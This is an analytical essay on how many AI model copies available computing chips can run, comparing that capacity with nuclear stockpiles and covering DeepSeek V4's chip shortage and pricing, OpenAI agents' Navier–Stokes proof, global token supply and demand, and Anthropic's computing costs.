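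Half of 1.74 million chips is 870,000, or 1.8 times the earlier figure for inference. If everything else stays the same, the median rises from 7 million workers to about 13 million. Across Epoch's 90 percent range for the new chip count, 1.25 to 2.19 million, that median would vary only from 9 to 16 million.

These numbers do not mean that OpenAI could replace 13 million employees, because they cover only the tasks a model can do. Stronger models have come out since, but they still fall short of a good employee on some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reports a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried tasks from Epoch's work and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

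How much Ord's hundredfold reduction matters depends on what the copies do. It would cut 13 million worker-equivalents to 130,000, a negligible addition to the world's workforce. But Epoch estimates that the leading AI companies together employ only about 10,000 people, so a company that assigned all the copies to AI research would still have 13 times that many worker-equivalents.

### Many slow copies or a few fast ones

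A company can also run fewer copies of a model at a higher speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, calculates this trade-off for an imagined model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. On 1,000 specialised future chips, the company could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each.

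The fast copies are 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Memory causes much of this loss. For each new token, a chip has to read the weights and a record of the text so far, and it works most efficiently when one reading of the weights serves many copies. A bomb programme can do something only roughly similar by putting more material into fewer, more powerful bombs, as the United States did in the 1950s.

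A count of H100-equivalents can be misleading because it measures arithmetic speed, and memory matters a great deal too. Epoch's list of findings reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The number of copies also depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist worldwide, assuming they run on cheap models. A count of agents is incomplete without knowing which models they run on, just as a count of bombs is incomplete without knowing their yields.

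### Copying a model and running it

In debates about how abruptly nuclear weapons changed the balance of power, some people argue that a four-year lead gave the United States a decisive advantage, whether or not it chose to use it, and that a lead in AI might do the same. Critics reply that nuclear bombs are a poor analogy for AI. They argue that the United States had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948 because physical goods take a long time to get from invention to mass production, while software is trivial to copy once it is written.

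Copying a model is easy, as the critics say. The weights of Dean's imagined model would take up 5 terabytes, which a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second could transfer in a little over an hour. But a copy produces no output until chips run it, so OpenAI could have stored a thousand copies of GPT-5 in 2025 without producing any extra tokens.

To produce more, OpenAI needed more chips or a more efficient model. Its total computing capacity grew 17-fold, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The official count of American bombs grew 13-fold between 1947 and 1949. The similar pace is a coincidence, but OpenAI's growth shows that AI capacity takes time to build. Still, the objection has some merit, because a developer starts with far more capacity than a state does after its first test.

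### The chips that trained the model

A first nuclear test uses only one bomb's worth of material, so a state can prove its design works when it has almost no other material. After the Trinity test in July 1945, the United States had enough plutonium and uranium for two more bombs. By contrast, a company needs tens of thousands of chips to train a leading AI model, and those chips can start running the model as soon as it is ready. If training takes 50,000 chips and an instance takes 50, the company can run 1,000 instances on the first day, each with many copies.

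This company would resemble the United States of July 1945 only if a single instance needed a large part of the chips that trained the model. Ord's hundredfold increase would reduce the 1,000 instances to ten. The parallel is therefore much stronger if future models need far more computing per task than the models of 2025.

A company also has other uses for its chips. Epoch found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have roughly doubled its inference capacity by moving all its research chips to running models, but that would have stopped work on their successors. The operators of the Savannah River reactors faced a similar choice between producing tritium and producing plutonium.

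The parallel fits best when someone has a model's weights but didn't train it, such as a thief or anyone who downloads an open-weight model like DeepSeek V4. They may have a model as good as the developer's but only enough chips to run a few instances.

### Reusing and renting chips

A chip can run a model day after day, so it is more like a reactor than like the plutonium that a bomb uses up. Its output is a rate of work. Epoch's figure of 7 million is the number of workers that OpenAI's chips could match every day for as long as the chips lasted.

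Unlike computing capacity, however, plutonium can be stored. In 1947 the United States could leave plutonium for dozens of bombs unused and turn it into weapons later. A developer with few chips cannot save their capacity for years and then run a million copies of its model for a week, because the time a chip spends idle is lost.

A developer can keep only the results of the work, such as software, research findings or training data for the next model. These results may be very valuable, so a small number of chips can still achieve much if the task is not urgent.

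Chips can also change users much faster than fissile material can. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably does not go to the leading developers. Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, over seven times what OpenAI was using. A company with a much better model and enough money could try to outbid other users for some of these chips, whereas no state could have rented several times its own plutonium output after a first test.

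The closest nuclear parallel to renting chips was Project E, under which British bombers relied on bombs in American custody. A developer that rents chips is dependent in a similar way, because the owner controls the building and the power supply.

Renting chips quickly is also harder than you would expect from these totals. OpenAI reportedly gets most of its computing through long-term contracts, so another company cannot simply take over the chips it uses. Spare capacity may also be scarce, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A developer that needed ten times more chips within a month would probably not find them.

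### Falling cost and smaller cores

The computing that a given task requires is falling very quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of AI performance in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

Reducing the computing needed for each task is like reducing the plutonium needed for each bomb. If the whole saving came from using less computing, the same chips could do 13 times as much of the same work after a year. Composite cores let the United States make at most three times as many bombs from its plutonium. A bomb always needs some minimum amount of material, but nobody knows how much further the computing per task can fall.

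The price of a given score falls faster on some tests than on others. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that a score of 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, whereas the average rate would produce a 47-fold fall in 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a decline of only 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites an earlier study that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

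Part of the price decline may not free any chips. A company can lower its prices by accepting a smaller profit, and a cheap model that matches an older one on a benchmark may do worse on other work. But Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score fell six times faster than the cost of computing. Better models and software, which let the same chips do more, must therefore account for much of the saving.

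Using more computing to train a model can reduce the computing needed to run it. Ord gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go. For each move, a search procedure consulted the program's neural network thousands of times and found better moves than the network could suggest alone. The developers then trained the network to predict the results of the search and repeated the cycle. Each round built some of the benefit of the search into the network's weights, so the program could use it without searching. If language models improve in the same way, the fall in the number of copies that Ord describes need not happen, or may last only until the next round of training.

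Epoch has a simple formula for this trade-off. If *T* is the computing spent on training and *I* the computing spent on running the model, output is proportional to

I × Tᶜ

where *c* is probably around 1, though the estimate is very uncertain. Doubling *I* doubles output, because twice as many copies can run. Doubling *T* as well makes each copy more efficient, so with *c* = 1 a company with twice the chips gets four times the output. Twice as many reactors, by contrast, make only twice as much plutonium. The formula holds only within limits, since developers can usually exchange training for inference over a range of a few powers of ten.

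The falling cost weakens Ord's argument but does not refute it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that a company pays for inference every time someone uses the model and cannot spread that cost as it can with training, but argues that the burden may not last because the cost of any given capability falls so fast. A model that needs 100 times too much computing becomes affordable in a little under two years if costs fall 13-fold a year, and in two to three years if they fall 5- to 10-fold. The United States took about three years after its first test to reach 50 bombs, so a delay that long could matter a great deal to a competitor or a government.

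The newest models may not become cheaper to use, because developers keep moving on to harder tasks. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asks whether agents' costs are growing along with the length of the tasks they can complete. But a rising cost per task is not enough to support the argument, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out. The useful measure is therefore the AI's cost as a share of the human cost.

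By Epoch's figures, an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 if a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 does. If a later model does eight hours of such work for $8 to $80, the engineer's cost also rises eightfold, so AI is still as cheap relative to the engineer. If the later model instead needs 100 times as much computing for the same one-hour task, at the same price per token, the cost rises to between $100 and $1,000. The company would then have a model that could do the job but would be too expensive to use in place of an engineer.

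## Running AI models at scale in 2026

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model and said it had too few advanced chips to offer the stronger version widely. In September about 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics in 88 hours, using perhaps 1 percent of the company's computing capacity. A chip shortage can limit a service with many customers, but a fairly small deployment of a good enough model can still have a large effect.

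### DeepSeek V4 and the wait for Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April in two sizes, Pro and Flash. It sold access to both through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model, and charged by the token. Fortune (2026) reports launch prices of $3.48 per million output tokens for Pro and $0.28 for Flash, compared with $30 at OpenAI and $25 at Anthropic.

Baptista reported at the launch that DeepSeek blamed the twelvefold difference between Pro and Flash on "constraints in high-end compute capacity", which also limited how much of Pro it could offer. Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, add that DeepSeek expected the constraints to last until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship large numbers of its Ascend 950 supernodes, groups of chips that work together like one computer. DeepSeek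 expected the price of Pro to fall sharply then.

DeepSeek offered a temporary 75 percent discount within days of the launch (Quartz, 2026). It made the discount permanent in May, then raised its prices again in August.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Off-peak price | Peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4-Pro | 24 yuan | 24 yuan |
| From late April | V4-Pro | 6 yuan | 6 yuan |
| From mid-August | V4-Pro | 13.5 yuan | 27 yuan |
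| From September | V4.1-Flash | 4 yuan | 8 yuan |

These prices are for a million tokens of output. Peak hours are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing.

New Huawei chips are unlikely to explain DeepSeek's price cut in May. Huawei first exhibited a physical Ascend 950 supernode, with 1,024 chips, at a Shanghai conference in July (Yang, 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*, "Supernodes Appear in Force at WAIC 2026"). Some customers may have received chips earlier, but Digital Pakistan notes that DeepSeek did not confirm whether better supply had made the cut possible. Costs were rising elsewhere in the industry. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and some large Chinese cloud companies had raised API prices by up to 463 percent, and that the price of the fast memory in AI chips had risen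 more than sixfold in six months.

Competition better explains the cut. *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the cut started a price war in which ByteDance and Tencent lowered their own prices. DeepSeek was also raising money and preparing to go public by August, so it had reason to want more customers even at a low profit. Because V4 has open weights, any company with enough chips could offer it more cheaply.

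A low price does not show that a company has plenty of chips, because the company can also ration a model by limiting requests. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists a limit of 500 simultaneous requests for Pro and 2,500 for Flash, presumably per customer account. DeepSeek may also have had spare capacity at night but too little during working hours.

The later price rises fit that pattern. On 29 June DeepSeek told customers that it would double its prices at peak hours to distribute resources better and make the service more stable. The surcharge seems not to have taken effect before August, since Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) describes the prices until then as flat rates. In mid-August the peak price of Pro rose to 4.5 times the old rate, above the original launch price. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) gives the company's stated aim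 as "to allocate resources more reasonably". A surcharge for weekday working hours points to a shortage of capacity at those hours, though pressure from investors could explain higher prices in general.

### How much the new chips helped

Huawei reportedly aimed to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950 chips in 2026, according to domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race*. Epoch AI estimates that each chip has about half the performance of an H100 and that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. If Huawei met its target, the chips would equal about 375,000 H100s, roughly a fifth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, and DeepSeek would have to share them with China's cloud companies. Epoch AI identifies memory as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price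 cut* reports that American export controls on chipmaking equipment also limit its output.

DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia*, 2026). If each chip has half the computing power of an H100, they would equal about 5 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Shan and Patel wrote in late October that DeepSeek still could not buy the computing it needed (*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026). They did not expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's technology until 2027 or 2028.

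Some of the chips were in use by December. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek announced that V4.1-Flash was already handling substantial traffic on Ascend 950 chips. Over two hours, the typical customer waited 0.28 seconds for the first token, then received about 138 tokens a second. Those are good speeds, but DeepSeek chose which two hours to publish, and the figures do not measure how many customers it could serve at once.

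Better models also relieved the shortage, and their effect is easier to see. At the end of July, DeepSeek released a version of V4-Flash with more training but the same architecture. It overtook the much larger Pro in independent tests, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. In September, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) said the new model let it serve more users at a lower cost, and planned to send it all requests for Pro from 14 September. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing services, reports that DeepSeek changed this plan before that date.

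TechNode (2026) lists V4.1-Flash at a third of Pro's launch price during peak hours and a sixth at other times. DeepSeek's April forecast therefore came true for customers who wanted Pro's quality and did not mind which model supplied it. Customers who had chosen Flash for its low price now paid about twice as much as in April, even off-peak.

DeepSeek's shortage also limited its own service more than it limited the use of V4. 19 companies offered the April version of Pro by October, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison on ModelIndex.ai. Baidu charged $0.34 for a million output tokens, less than a tenth of DeepSeek's August peak price for the newer version. Providers also didn't need the latest chips. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how to serve the model on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that remains in wide use.

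### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions in mathematics. It used a model it had been training only since 28 August. The agents, copies of the model that could run code and read stored web pages, worked in groups and sent each other messages. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem and later passed the best ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents. GPT-6 Astra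 then took 17 hours to write and verify a computer-checked version of the proof.

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output on this problem and 300 billion on all the problems they tried. For Navier–Stokes alone, that is 410,000 tokens a second, or about 41 for each agent if 10,000 were running throughout. OpenAI has not published the share of its capacity that this took, but two rough methods give an idea:

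- **By tokens.** All the problems together took about 82 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI's median estimate for what OpenAI's chips could produce was 19 trillion a day in October 2025, so the share is about 0.4 percent.
- **By money.** Executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $500 million in 88 hours. A cost of $5 million would be 1 percent.

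The token method may underestimate the share, because the new model probably needs more computing per token than GPT-5 and the count leaves out the text the agents read. But OpenAI's capacity had grown since 2025, which would make the true share smaller. Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. That would be 3 percent of the computing budget for those 88 hours, though a public price normally includes some profit. A share of around 1 percent, excluding the cost of training the model, seems reasonable.

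If each agent had needed 100 times more computing, as in Ord's example, OpenAI could still have done the same work by using roughly its entire capacity for 88 hours, or 1 percent of it for a year. A year's delay would matter in a race to publish a proof, but the result would be just as valuable to mathematics.

An earlier result in the same project took far less computing. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can also break down, here with no outside force. If they worked at the same speed as the later group, they produced about 740 million tokens, which would cost about $37,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public price. A university department could afford that, but it could not have used OpenAI's unreleased model. For this kind of work, access to the best model mattered more than having many chips.

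Mathematics suits a small deployment unusually well because one correct proof is enough, no physical experiment is needed, and a computer can check the answer. By contrast, a company that wants AI to handle its customers' questions needs computing power in proportion to the number of customers. Even OpenAI had to choose between problems, and it moved agents from the other Millennium Prize Problems to Navier–Stokes once that looked most promising.

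### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's newest chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters and roughly the abilities of GPT-5. It counted the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, which provided about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

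Answering a request takes two steps. The chips first process the whole input at once, and the speed of their arithmetic limits this step. They then generate the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's weights for each token, so memory speed is usually the limit. Operators can overlap the two steps by processing the input of one batch of requests while generating the answers to another. The overlapped work then takes as long as all its arithmetic or all its memory traffic, whichever is longer.

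Consider requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Before adjusting for real-world losses, Epoch AI's formula for the time in milliseconds is

time = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*)

where *B* is the number of requests in the batch. The 869 is almost entirely the time needed to read the weights 1,000 times, which is the same for one request as for hundreds. With 100 requests the rack takes 919 milliseconds and produces about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 requests it takes about 1,300 milliseconds and produces 667,000 tokens a second. Larger batches add nothing, because arithmetic has become the limit.

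Epoch AI compared its model with 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips reached about 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. It also allowed for a common technique in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them, and arrived at about 400,000 tokens a second for each GB200 rack. The last column below divides the world total by the 410,000 tokens a second of the Navier–Stokes work.

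| Tokens of input per 1,000 of output | World output per second | Navier–Stokes efforts at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion tokens | about 49,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion tokens | about 15,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million tokens | about 1,200 |

The last column assumes that OpenAI's model needs no more computing per token than Kimi K2.6. It probably needs much more, so the true numbers are lower. Even if they are ten times lower, the world's chips could run more than a hundred such efforts at once.

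The range from 500 million to 20 billion comes mainly from differences in input length. AI agents often work with long inputs, such as a large program and everything they have done to it so far. DeepSeek's requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens in its December figures, close to Epoch AI's longest case. However, DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of that input for earlier requests. Epoch AI treated each request as new, so it may have underestimated how much of this work the chips can do.

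### Supply and demand

Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Arithmetic speed is growing at that rate and memory speed at 4.1-fold, and whichever grows more slowly limits capacity in the long run.

Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has an estimate for all providers. Epoch AI also calculated that software engineers who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as Meta's employees did, or as heavily as Apple allows some of its engineers to.

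At these growth rates, the ratio of demand to supply almost triples each year. If the world needs 200 million tokens a second and can produce 20 billion, demand will catch up in a little over four years. If it needs 4 billion and can produce only 500 million, demand is already eight times supply. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is probably near, especially for agents with long inputs, but its figures are consistent with almost any date between now and 2030.

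The forecast also depends on treating all tokens as similar. Much of the growth may come from small models that need little computing, such as those that summarise search results. If the cost of a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, users can move to smaller models without losing quality, as DeepSeek's customers did when Flash overtook Pro. But cheaper models also attract new uses, so total demand for chips may not fall.

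AI chips were becoming scarcer in 2026. The cost of renting them had risen by about 30 percent by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Yet some of the work they did became cheaper. In September, OpenAI offered a small model, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.50 per million output tokens, slightly less than V4.1-Flash cost off-peak.

For now, the leading developers can grow faster than the chip supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that a 20 percent share would reach about 80 percent within five years if the two companies' computing power quadrupled every year while the world's tripled. After that, they could grow no faster than the chip industry. Until then, the shortage will mainly affect companies that cannot pay as much.

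### What short-term computing cost Anthropic

Anthropic needed more chips quickly in 2026 because its sales were growing very fast. Its computing bill reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. It also agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for part of one data centre and all of another, which had computing power equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. For comparison, OpenAI spent about $16 billion on all its computing in 2025.

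Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, about 3 percent of its $17 billion revenue, after a profit in the previous quarter, according to a securities filing of 2 November described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Because Anthropic could raise money easily, the chip shortage raised its costs but did not stop it from expanding.

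Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. A lack of chips may have contributed, but no company could keep more than doubling its revenue every quarter for long. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Long-term contracts should make Anthropic less dependent on expensive short-term ones, but it will have to pay for the capacity even if demand is lower than it expects.

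### Limits on access to finished models

A developer may restrict a finished model because it considers the model dangerous, because a high price is more profitable, or because it has too few chips. The timing of a restriction can help distinguish these reasons. Anthropic reduced customers' quotas during peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, which suggests a lack of capacity, since a model's danger doesn't depend on the time of day. Price rises are more ambiguous. Fortune reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited usage to manage surging demand, but a company with popular products might raise its prices even if it had chips to spare.

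DeepSeek V4-Pro is a clearer case, because the company itself blamed the limits on a lack of computing power. Safety cannot have been the reason, since DeepSeek had published the weights for anyone to download. Price alone does not explain the limits either, because DeepSeek still allowed fewer simultaneous requests for Pro than for Flash after raising the price in August.

The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was also unavailable to customers in September, though this was because OpenAI was still training it, not because the company was holding back a finished model for lack of chips.
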